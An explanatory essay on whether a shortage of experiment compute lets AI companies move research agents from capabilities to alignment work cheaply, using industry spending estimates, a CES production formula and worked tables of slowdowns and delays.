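# Does a shortage of experiment compute make it cheap to move AI research agents to alignment?

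## What AI research uses: people, agents and computing power

Research at an artificial intelligence (AI) company uses labour and computing power. The labour consists of having ideas, writing code, setting up tests and interpreting the results. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a large part of it. The computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips that companies rent or buy by the tens of thousands. Some people argue that compute is much scarcer than labour. If they are right, a company could move many of its AI agents from making models more capable to making them safe, and its progress on capabilities would slow only a little. That conclusion depends on how much labour and compute each part of the research process uses.

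### Capabilities, alignment and the agents that work on them

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same for less money. It covers changes to how a model learns, the data it learns from, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. An alignment researcher might build tests that catch a model deceiving its users, look for ways to interpret a model's internal computations, or use one model to check another's work. The two fields overlap. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers came largely out of alignment work, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. An agent moved from capabilities research to alignment research may therefore still advance capabilities.

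A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks with limited human direction. It consists of a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it on a computer, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model after each batch of training text) learns faster than the old one. She writes a paragraph of instructions in the morning. The agent reads the training code, makes the change and launches a short test. The test crashes, so the agent fixes it and runs it again, and by evening it returns a plot and a page of findings. She notices that the comparison is unfair because the old optimiser ran with badly chosen settings, so she has the agent redo it overnight.

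That sketch is close to what the AI company Anthropic reports. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) says the company told prospective investors that it relies more and more on its model Claude for writing and checking code, for experiments, for preparing training data, and for automated evaluations and safety audits. Its engineers have shifted from writing code themselves towards instructing Claude and checking its output. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes tracking how much AI research AI does. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work, but Claude does the bulk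 of it. The company does not claim that Claude works fully autonomously on any part of the research it measured.

Diversion means moving research agents from capabilities research to alignment research. This is mechanically easy because the agents can all be copies of one model, so the company doesn't need to hire anyone or retrain anything. It changes the agents' instructions, gives them access to different code and data, and assigns different people to review their output. The review takes up those people's time, but without it an agent may produce a lot of work that is confidently stated and wrong. The chips that run the agents move with them, while the chips that ran their experiments stay with capabilities research unless the company separately decides to move them. A company that diverts only agents therefore reduces the labour available for capabilities research but not the capacity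 for experiments.

### Three uses for the same chips

Companies use their research chips in three ways. The best known is the final training run, the long job that produces the model released to the public. The computing power for this run is called training compute. Before that run, researchers do test runs of every size to learn from the results, and these use experiment compute. The newest use is running research agents, which takes agent compute. Agent compute is a form of inference compute, which is computing power used to run a finished model rather than train one. Answering customers' questions also uses inference compute, but it isn't research.

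Economists who model AI progress make nearly the same distinctions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat experiment compute and inference compute as inputs to better algorithms, alongside human labour and the abilities of existing AI systems. Training compute enters at a later step, where it combines with those algorithms to produce a capable model. Shortages of different kinds of compute can therefore have different effects. A company with too little training compute has good methods but a small model, whereas one with too little experiment compute has plenty of ideas but cannot tell which of them work.

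### One idea, from proposal to large test

As the example of the new optimiser shows, research uses its two inputs unevenly. Researchers start with small tests because they need far less compute. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs roughly a hundred times the compute. But some changes help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes and attempt a large run only if the gain holds up as the models grow.

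Suppose the company's next final training run will take 100 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). That is plausible for a large model. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, or about 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. The other figures in the table are invented for illustration. In the example, the company starts with twenty ideas, including the optimiser, and drops most of them along the way.

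| Stage | Ideas that reach it | Labour per idea | Chip-hours per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and code | 20 | 10 days | almost none |
| Small tests (40 short runs) | 20 | 5 days | 20,000 |
| Medium tests (6 longer runs) | 5 | 4 days | 120,000 |
| Large test (1 run, a twentieth of the final run) | 1 | 4 days | 5,000,000 |

The company uses 324 days of labour and 6 million chip-hours on all twenty ideas. About 93% of the labour goes into the first two stages, before any idea has had a medium test. About 83% of the compute goes into the single large test. Epoch AI gives $2 per chip-hour as the general cloud price for these chips. At that price, the large test costs $10 million and all the small tests together cost $800,000.

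In real projects, ideas go back a stage, and a company would probably combine several promising changes in one large test rather than test each separately. Some research also doesn't follow these stages. An engineer who rewrites software so that the chips waste less time can often confirm the gain on a handful of machines in an afternoon, and work on the later phases of training can start from an existing model. The case for diverting agents to alignment depends partly on how much research needs the expensive last step, which invented numbers can't establish.

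Agents can do the labour in every row of the table. They write the code, launch the tests and read the results. Running the agents also uses some chip time for each hour of work, which the table doesn't include.

### How companies divide their research compute

Epoch AI's study of OpenAI is the best-known attempt to find out how compute is divided between final runs and everything else. It uses press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. These put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It added this to the training figure, because nobody outside OpenAI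 knows how the company separates training from research, and got a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it calculated this from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, it estimated how many arithmetic operations each run needed and converted that into money. The estimates for all the final runs add up to roughly $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

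All of these inputs are uncertain. The investor documents contained projections for the last quarter of the year, and the two-year assumption is a guess. But final runs remain a minority of R&D spending under other assumptions. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, the R&D total rises to $6 billion and the share of final runs falls to about 8%. With no spreading, the total is $4 billion and the share is about 12%. Even with cluster size, duration and price all at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion total.

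In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they spend on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released. The paper counts model releases from a period one quarter later than the spending, because companies pay for a model's compute some months before they release it. By this comparison, final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 9.6% of OpenAI's spending.

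MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share of final runs to about 12%, but that is too low, because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure of 12.3% may be too high, because the disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but omits hardware that Z.ai owns. Denain and Wu also had to guess how efficiently each company used its chips, and their main text and appendix give different ranges for one phase of training. None of these problems looks large enough to raise the share of final runs above half.

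They note that the percentages are shares of money. Final runs would take a larger share if compute were counted in arithmetic operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with jobs failing and machines waiting between runs. Money is probably still the better measure for the question of diversion, because nobody else can use a chip while it waits for an experiment to restart.

Denain and Wu also checked whether companies behind the frontier spend proportionately more on final runs, since they can copy what the leaders have found and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to conclude much more.

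The estimates show that around nine tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute went to something other than final runs of released models, which is a narrower finding than the title of the OpenAI study suggests. That share includes experiments of all sizes, among them the large "derisking" runs that rehearse a final run, but also the generation of artificial training data and the training of models that OpenAI never released. No published figure separates these uses.

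More recent figures are larger but less detailed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports, based on that filing, that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. After allowing for free users, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. The equivalent share a year earlier was about half. Spending is growing so fast that proportions from 2024 may be a poor guide. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2024.

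Anthropic's $5.93 billion figure combines all three research uses. "Internal use" includes the agents, which hardly mattered in 2024 because few agents could do useful research. Rai reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Customer prices don't show what the compute costs Anthropic, so this gives no reliable share for agent compute, but the share can no longer be trivial. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of R&D spending between people, data, experiment compute and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

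### Marginal product, complements and substitutes

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with all other inputs held fixed. Economists use it to measure what a company would lose by using a little less of an input, which can't be determined from how much the company spends on that input alone.

In a bakery with one oven, one baker can't keep the oven full, so a second adds a lot of bread. Four bakers can keep it full all day. A fifth then adds almost no bread, however skilled she is, because her loaves have to wait for the oven. Her marginal product is close to zero, even though the bakery would make no bread without any bakers. If she spent her mornings on the accounts instead, the bakery would sell about as much bread as before.

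Bakers and ovens are complements, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. Bakers and dough-mixing machines are closer to substitutes, because a machine can knead dough in a baker's place, so a bakery can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between. For example, a clever baker who is short of oven space might make up for it, up to a point, by shaping loaves so that more fit on a tray or by making flatbread on the stove.

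A surplus agent is one whose removal from capabilities research would barely slow it, like the fifth baker sharing a single oven. The oven here is experiment compute. Whether a company has surplus agents depends partly on how well agents' work can substitute for experiments, and partly on how many agents it already runs for each chip it can spare for testing. More experiment compute would make surplus agents useful, just as a second and third oven would give the fifth baker work to do.

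## The argument for cheap diversion, premise by premise

A company with surplus agents could put them on alignment research and give up very little progress on capabilities. The argument that the big AI companies are in this position, or soon will be, has four premises:

1. Experiment compute, rather than labour, limits capabilities research.
2. Beyond some number of agents, an extra agent therefore adds little to capabilities research.
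3. Moving agents to alignment does not take scarce compute away from capabilities research.
4. Alignment research can use the agents without experiments as large as those that capabilities research needs.

Diversion is "cheap" if it slows capabilities research by a much smaller percentage than the share of agents moved. For a company that moves half of its 10,000 research agents to alignment, a 3% slowdown would count as cheap and a 40% slowdown would not. Premises 1 to 3 concern the size of the slowdown, and premise 4 concerns whether the company gains anything from moving the agents.

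### What fails without each premise

If labour is the limit instead of compute, the company has idle chips because nobody has prepared a test worth running on them. Each agent it moves to alignment leaves more chips idle, so diversion slows the agents' previous research about as much as one would naively expect. The evidence on whether compute is the limit is split, even within a single paper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that labour can readily replace compute under one model of AI research but hardly at all under another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

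Premise 2 requires more than a shortage of compute. Even when chips are scarce, an extra agent may be useful because it gets more out of them. It might find a bug the day before a $10 million test, or stop a run that clearly won't produce useful results. The extra agent adds little only once other agents have already made most of these savings, so the number of agents matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. That figure alone doesn't show whether the last few thousand add anything.

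Diversion would slow a company's AI progress substantially if the company moved enough of its agents to alignment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their present human researchers. Premise 2 is compatible with that, because when experiment compute is scarce, the last agents added can contribute almost nothing even though the first few contribute most of the progress.

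Premise 3 is easy to overlook because moving an agent looks like moving a person, except that an agent needs chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If any chip can run either an agent or an experiment, a company short of experiment compute can switch off its surplus agents instead of moving them to alignment, and use their chips for queued experiments. Moving the agents to alignment then means giving up the experiments that those chips would have run.

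The more chips the agents occupy, the more moving them to alignment slows capabilities research. In Gan's main scenario, halving the compute for capabilities research cuts its pace by 29%. By the same formula, losing a tenth of the compute cuts the pace by about 5%, and losing a hundredth cuts it by half a percent. These figures depend on an assumption about how progress responds to compute, and Gan doesn't distinguish compute for running agents from compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves the division of compute among other uses to later work.

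Another worry about premise 3 is that a well-run company would shift chips from agents to experiments until an extra chip did as much good running agents as running experiments. It would then not be running agents that add almost nothing, unless agents used so little compute that switching them off wasn't worth the trouble.

If premise 4 is false, agents moved to alignment research will be short of compute there too. The company can leave them short of experiments, in which case moving them takes little from capabilities research but adds little to alignment. Or it can move experiment compute along with them, which takes away the input that is scarcest in capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, either for experiments done in advance or for monitoring AI systems while they run. Premise 4 can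 still hold, because it requires only that there be enough useful work with modest experiments to occupy the agents, even if other alignment work needs far more compute.

### Where the argument comes from

No published paper seems to set out all four premises together. The argument appears mainly in forum comments, an interview and one informal forecast. Several of its parts appeared in response to a sceptical post by Michael Dickens, *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025). Dickens examined a plan he called "alignment bootstrapping", in which developers build AI that is good enough to do AI research but too weak to be an existential threat, then use it to speed up alignment research. He found versions of the plan at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in proposals by individual safety researchers.

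In an April 2025 comment on the post, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that everyone agrees capabilities research needs a great deal of compute, while much current safety research doesn't. He knew of no safety work with experiments close to the scale of training a frontier model. A company might therefore put most of its resources into capabilities and still help safety more, because safety would gain so much labour in absolute terms. He added that he didn't feel well informed about how much compute safety research needs. As a counterexample, another comment in the thread cited Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who expected that finding every feature inside a model would take much more compute than training it.

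You's comment covers premises 1 and 4. In his scenario, safety benefits even if the company never changes how it divides its resources, so no agents have to move. A longer reply in the same thread also assumes a fixed division, with 5% of resources going to alignment. The commenter imagines someone worrying that AI will speed up AI research too much for alignment to keep up, and replies that AI will speed up alignment too, perhaps by more, "due to compute bottlenecks hitting capabilities harder". The commenter adds that researchers could in principle solve much of alignment by theory alone, which is harder to imagine for capabilities. Dickens was sympathetic to theoretical work but pointed out a conflict with Anthropic's position that it needs to build frontier systems to do safety research on them.

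The fullest written version of the argument is "World 2", one of two scenarios in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In this scenario, capabilities depend mostly on huge increases in compute, so the extra labour from AI barely speeds them up, while safety research makes rapid progress. The forecast scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on how much they would gain from automation. One factor compares compute with labour, and a high score means that extra labour helps. On that factor, the safety areas average about 8.1 and the capabilities areas about 4.5.

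Those averages support the argument, but scores vary widely within capabilities research. Improving the algorithms for a model's initial training scores 2.1, while building the software around an agent scores 6.6, nearly as high as some of the safety areas. So premise 1 may hold for researchers who design the next big model but not for those who build agent software. The scores are also informed guesses, which combine one person's judgements, made over about a week, with ratings from chatbots.

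The forecast's overall conclusion, that most areas of capabilities research will speed up before safety research does, goes against World 2. The main reason it gives is that capabilities researchers get clearer signals of success and do more routine engineering. Moving agents to alignment might still slow capabilities research very little, but the forecast weakens the case for moving them. Agents could be nearly useless at the margin in capabilities research and still not be much good at alignment.

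### What diversion costs and whether a company will choose it

Dickens's main objection was that he expected AI companies to use human-level AI mostly for capabilities work. They already employ plenty of people who could work on alignment, and they put most of them on capabilities. He argued that a company in the lead will have a rival a few months behind, and so will always have a reason to postpone moving its AI to alignment.

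The comparison with people is weaker evidence about cost than it looks. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and they compete hard for the good ones, presumably because each one adds a lot. A company that refuses to move a scarce researcher may still be willing to move the thirty-thousandth copy of an agent. What its staffing does reveal is how much it values alignment relative to staying ahead, and on that point I think Dickens's evidence is strong. <br>

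A company is more likely to move agents to alignment if doing so slows capabilities research only a little, but it still might not. Slowing that research by 3% for a year leaves the company about 11 days behind where it would otherwise have been. It might accept that delay if it had a three-month lead, but might not if it were level with a rival. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had available, so a company could also earn money by using a surplus agent's chips to serve customers.

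Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reached a conclusion close to Dickens's in an interview recorded in October 2025, which 80,000 Hours (2026) published as *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...*. She said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI increasingly for safety work, but none makes "quantitative claims" about what fraction of its AI labour will go to safety once AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. She thought the most likely way for the plan to fail was that companies under competitive pressure would never move their AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might have only 100 of them working on safety.

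As Gan notes, OpenAI stated a fraction earlier, in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. But the pledge covered a fixed stock of compute and didn't commit any share of OpenAI's future agents.

Cotra would like companies to gradually raise the share of their internal inference compute that goes to safety as AI improves, so that they don't have to make one enormous jump at the end. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments require companies to spend some percentage of their compute on safety research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes incentives to move resources towards safer automation or wider use of AI once automated research crosses a risk threshold. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that such laws would be hard to enforce, because regulators would need deep technical knowledge to decide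 what counts as safety research. If companies lose little by moving AI agents to alignment, they have less reason to resist these rules, but they can still relabel capabilities work as safety.

### Other reasons an extra agent may add little

At least three problems besides a shortage of experiment compute can cause a company's last thousand agents to contribute almost nothing. A company that sees this result and concludes that it is short of compute could easily be wrong.

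Agents may duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons why adding researchers brings diminishing returns, along with the difficulty of splitting valuable research into parallel parts. Copies of one model seem especially prone to duplication, since they are likely to have similar ideas when they receive similar instructions. More chips would let agents repeat each other's tests. Giving them different problems, such as those in alignment research, would help more.

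Human review may be the limit instead. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They also report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. An agent that is waiting for someone to read its last result won't work any faster with more chips. It won't necessarily work faster on alignment either, where results can be harder to check. In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research that relies on experiments, but much less so about conceptual work, which people can often check only by thinking it through.

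Poor research judgement is the hardest problem to distinguish from a compute shortage, because agents that choose bad experiments keep every chip busy. Buying more compute would let the company run more tests, but choosing better experiments would get more out of the chips it already has. Moving these agents to alignment would waste less compute but wouldn't produce much good alignment research. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that alignment's main bottleneck is the judgement needed to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which of them matter. He doesn't expect AI to replace that judgement within 18 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption that alignment research will become more productive simply because AI becomes more capable.

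| Why an extra agent adds little | What would make it useful | Would it be useful in alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little experiment compute | More chips for experiments | Yes, if the work needs only modest experiments |
| Duplicated work | More distinct problems | Probably |
| Too little human review | More reviewers, or automated review that people can trust | Only if alignment has reviewers to spare |
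| Poor research judgement | Better agents or closer direction | Probably not |

Cheap diversion doesn't prove that compute is scarce, because a shortage of human reviewers can also make diversion cheap. A company that has just opened a data centre might have half its chips idle while it runs 2,000 agents on capabilities, each able to finish one piece of work a day. Sixty people each check ten results a day, and the company uses only checked results. It therefore gets 600 usable results a day, and doubling its chips wouldn't raise that number. It could move 1,400 agents to alignment and still get 600.

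The company can move 1,000 agents to alignment and still get its 600 capabilities results, even though premise 1 is false. But if the alignment team has five reviewers, it can use only 50 results a day, and 950 of the new agents are as superfluous there as they were before. To get more out of them, the company has to move reviewers too, and capabilities research loses ten results a day for each reviewer moved.

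A surplus of agents waiting for human review may not last. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand more review to AI, because once agents do most of the work, each remaining human step delays more of it. As those steps disappear, the waiting agents become productive, and moving them to alignment sacrifices more of their other work. A compute shortage, by contrast, gets worse if companies add agents without adding chips, and each extra agent becomes less valuable.

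### Why an intelligence explosion could still happen

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI software, the improved AI does still more research, and years of progress take months or less without better chips. This could still happen during a compute shortage so severe that moving some agents to alignment would barely slow AI progress. The slowdown from moving agents depends on how much the last agents added contribute, whereas an explosion depends on how fast the whole system improves over time.

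Suppose that 20,000 agents make capabilities research run at ten times its old pace and 40,000 make it run at 10.3 times. Moving half of the 40,000 to alignment slows capabilities research by about 3%, but it still runs at ten times its old pace. It can also keep accelerating without more agents, because better algorithms may let the company run the same experiments with less compute, and better agents may choose more informative experiments.

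This only partly reconciles the two claims. Chan and colleagues conclude from the available data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They think nobody yet knows whether experiments do. If experiments do need that much more compute, and labour can't replace them, then moving agents to alignment slows capabilities research very little and no explosion occurs. If agents can easily do without large experiments, an explosion is more likely and moving agents slows capabilities research more. In the wide range between those cases, an explosion can occur even though moving agents would slow capabilities research only a little.

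The absence of an intelligence explosion wouldn't mean that a company could move agents to alignment with little loss of progress, either. Progress could fail to accelerate because good ideas get steadily harder to find, even while every agent helps find them. Chan and colleagues describe this with *r*, the returns to research effort after full automation. Progress gradually fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with considerable uncertainty. But even if *r* were well below 1, a company couldn't infer from it how much progress it would lose by moving its last thousand agents.

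An explosion would, however, make a small delay matter more. At ten times the old pace, a company that falls 11 days behind loses as much progress as it used to make in nearly four months. A company that would accept a 3% slowdown in ordinary times may refuse it during an explosion.

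## Calculating what diversion costs

Moving half of a company's agents to alignment might slow capabilities research by 3% or by 40%, depending largely on how well labour can substitute for experiment compute. People on both sides of the argument about compute shortages use a standard economic formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other.

### The formula

R = [αE^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

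R is research effort, the combined effect of labour and compute on the rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a company reach a given capability with less training compute. E is experiment compute, and N is research labour, including both the company's researchers and its agents. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu count agents by the number of copies that the company's inference compute can run, assuming that one copy fully replaces one researcher. All three quantities equal 1 at a starting date, so N = 100 means a hundred times the labour that the company had then.

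The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At the starting date, 1% more compute raises research effort by α percent, and 1% more labour raises it by 1−α percent.

The exponent ρ equals (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. It can easily swap one for the other if σ is 2, but if σ is 0.5 it can replace little of its labour and mostly has to accept the higher pay. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^α × N^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

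Economists call the general formula CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ stays the same however much labour and compute the company has. Doubling both inputs always doubles R, so the ratio of labour to compute determines what share of R a company loses when it gives up half its labour.

### The ceiling on what labour can add

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and N^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Eventually only the compute term matters, so research effort can't rise above α^(1/ρ) × E, however much labour is added. Doubling experiment compute would double this ceiling.

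In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson calculated the ceiling on how much faster AI software could improve if a company had unlimited AI labour but no new chips. He set α to 0.5 and E to 1. The table below adds the matching values of σ.

| ρ | σ | Highest possible research effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
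| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ, which come mostly from other industries, range from −1.2 to −0.15. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 32 to infinity.

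A company can be far below the ceiling on what labour can achieve. At σ = 0.71 it needs about 17 times its starting labour to get halfway there, and at σ = 0.83 it needs about 14,000 times. So a company could face a hard ceiling and still have no surplus agents, because every agent it can run is still useful.

The ceiling may also apply to some kinds of labour more than others, which the CES formula can't show because it has a single N for all of them. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, separates coding from "research taste", which means choosing good experiments and learning from them. In that model, better automated coding matters less as experiment compute runs short, but better taste keeps helping because it gets more out of each experiment. If the model is right, a company loses little by moving agents that write code,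 but more by moving agents that decide what to test.

### Giving up half the labour

Suppose a company starts with E = 1 and N = 1, and that α is 0.5. It adds agents until its labour reaches 100, while its experiment compute stays at 1. It then diverts 50 units of that labour to alignment. These numbers are illustrative.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. Research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98, before the move and 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/50), or 1.96, afterwards. Moving half the company's labour therefore reduces its research effort by about 1%.

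| σ | Effort with 100 units of labour | Effort with 50 units | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1% |
| 0.71 | 3.92 | 3.52 | 10% |
| 0.83 | 5.99 | 4.87 | 19% |
| 1 | 10.00 | 7.07 | 29% |
| 2.58 | 35.4 | 18.6 | 48% |

The value 0.71 matches an estimate for American manufacturing, and 2.58 is the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies. Their lower estimate is close to zero, and at zero the move would cause no loss.

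Diverting agents clearly sacrifices little research output at σ = 0.5 and still fairly little at 0.71. At σ = 1 the loss is substantial, because halving the labour reduces output by 29% whether the company goes from 100 units to 50 or from a million to half a million. Above 1, compute hardly limits research and the loss approaches 50%.

The loss of research effort also grows faster than the share of labour diverted. At σ = 0.71, diverting a tenth of the labour reduces research effort by 1.5%, diverting half reduces it by 10%, and diverting nine tenths reduces it by 37.5%. A company could therefore lose very little from its first diversion and more from the next, even if both are the same size.

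### Converting lost effort into lost days

A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to split the credit is by logarithms. Algorithms then supply ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or about 41%, of the growth.

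If a company loses 10% of its research effort, algorithmic progress slows by 10% and the growth of effective compute slows by about 4%. Over a year, that puts the company 15 days behind where it would have been. The same calculation gives a delay of between 1 and 2 days at σ = 0.5, 28 days at 0.83, 43 days at 1, and 70 days at 2.58. A company that slowed every source of progress by 10% would fall 36 or 37 days behind, but diverting agents doesn't stop it from buying chips for bigger training runs.

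The growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year for initial training alone, and 3.5x or 10x a year across all the methods that go into a model. They put growth in training compute at 4x to 5x a year. If algorithms improve 10x a year and compute grows 4x, algorithms supply 62% of the growth, so a 10% loss of effort delays progress by 23 days and a 29% loss delays it by 67 days.

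The conversion also makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that returns are proportional, so 10% less effort slows algorithmic progress by 10%. The second is that progress doesn't compound, so falling behind this year makes next year's research neither harder nor easier.

Proportional returns give an implausible result if the 3x figure describes the company before it had agents. At σ = 1, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold. Algorithms would then improve by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, in one year, whereas the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite is a factor of 10. So if labour has grown a hundredfold, either σ is below 1 or effort has sharply diminishing returns. The figures in days avoid this problem because 3x there is the company's pace with all its agents still on capabilities research.

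### When extra agents add less than their numbers suggest

Agents that work in parallel often duplicate each other's work, so each additional agent contributes less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls this the "stepping on toes effect".

Whitfill and Wu allow for this by replacing research effort R with R^λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up algorithmic progress by only 41%, and a company that loses 29% of its research effort slows its algorithmic progress by 16%. A λ below 1 reduces the slowdown from diverting agents at every value of σ, because the agents contributed less in the first place.

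That version applies the penalty to labour and compute together. Arguably, it should apply only to labour, since two experiments can run side by side without coordination. With λ = 0.5 on labour alone, the company's 100 units of labour do the work of 10, and after the move its 50 units do the work of about 7.

| σ | Slowdown with no penalty | Penalty on all research effort | Penalty on labour only |
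|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.71 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.83 | 19% | 10% | 13% |
| 1 | 29% | 16% | 16% |
| 2.58 | 48% | 28% | 24% |

At σ = 0.5, the labour-only penalty raises the loss from diversion from 1% to 4%. Without the penalty, 100 units of labour nearly exhaust what the company can do with its experiment compute. The penalty reduces them to the work of 10 units, so diverting some of them slows the company's research more. The gain from the penalty therefore depends on what causes the crowding, which nobody seems to have measured for agents.

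Human work can limit research more tightly than compute does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which took about 15 hours to build and write up, treats research as a set of tasks that can't replace one another. If AI automates a fraction f of them and does them much faster than people could, labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−f). Automating 99% of tasks gives the hundredfold increase in the example, but people doing the last 1% then set the pace. If the company diverts half its agents, the rest still finish the automated tasks far faster than people finish theirs, so research labour stays close to 100. Diversion would then barely slow research, even though METR combines labour and compute with σ = 1.

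### Whether the starting mix was balanced

Setting α to 0.5 with both inputs at 1 means assuming that, at the start, 1% more labour would have helped the company exactly as much as 1% more compute. A commenter on Davidson's post called this choice arbitrary and argued that such a balance would be an astonishing coincidence when compute has grown so much faster than labour.

The commenter imagined a world with all of today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than an ordinary one. Bob could take his own situation as the baseline, set ρ to −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make AI progress only a few times faster. That conclusion is absurd because the real AI industry, with a few thousand ordinary researchers, already moves far faster than Bob. A field with today's researchers but only an abacus for compute could make the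 same error and conclude that modern chips would barely help.

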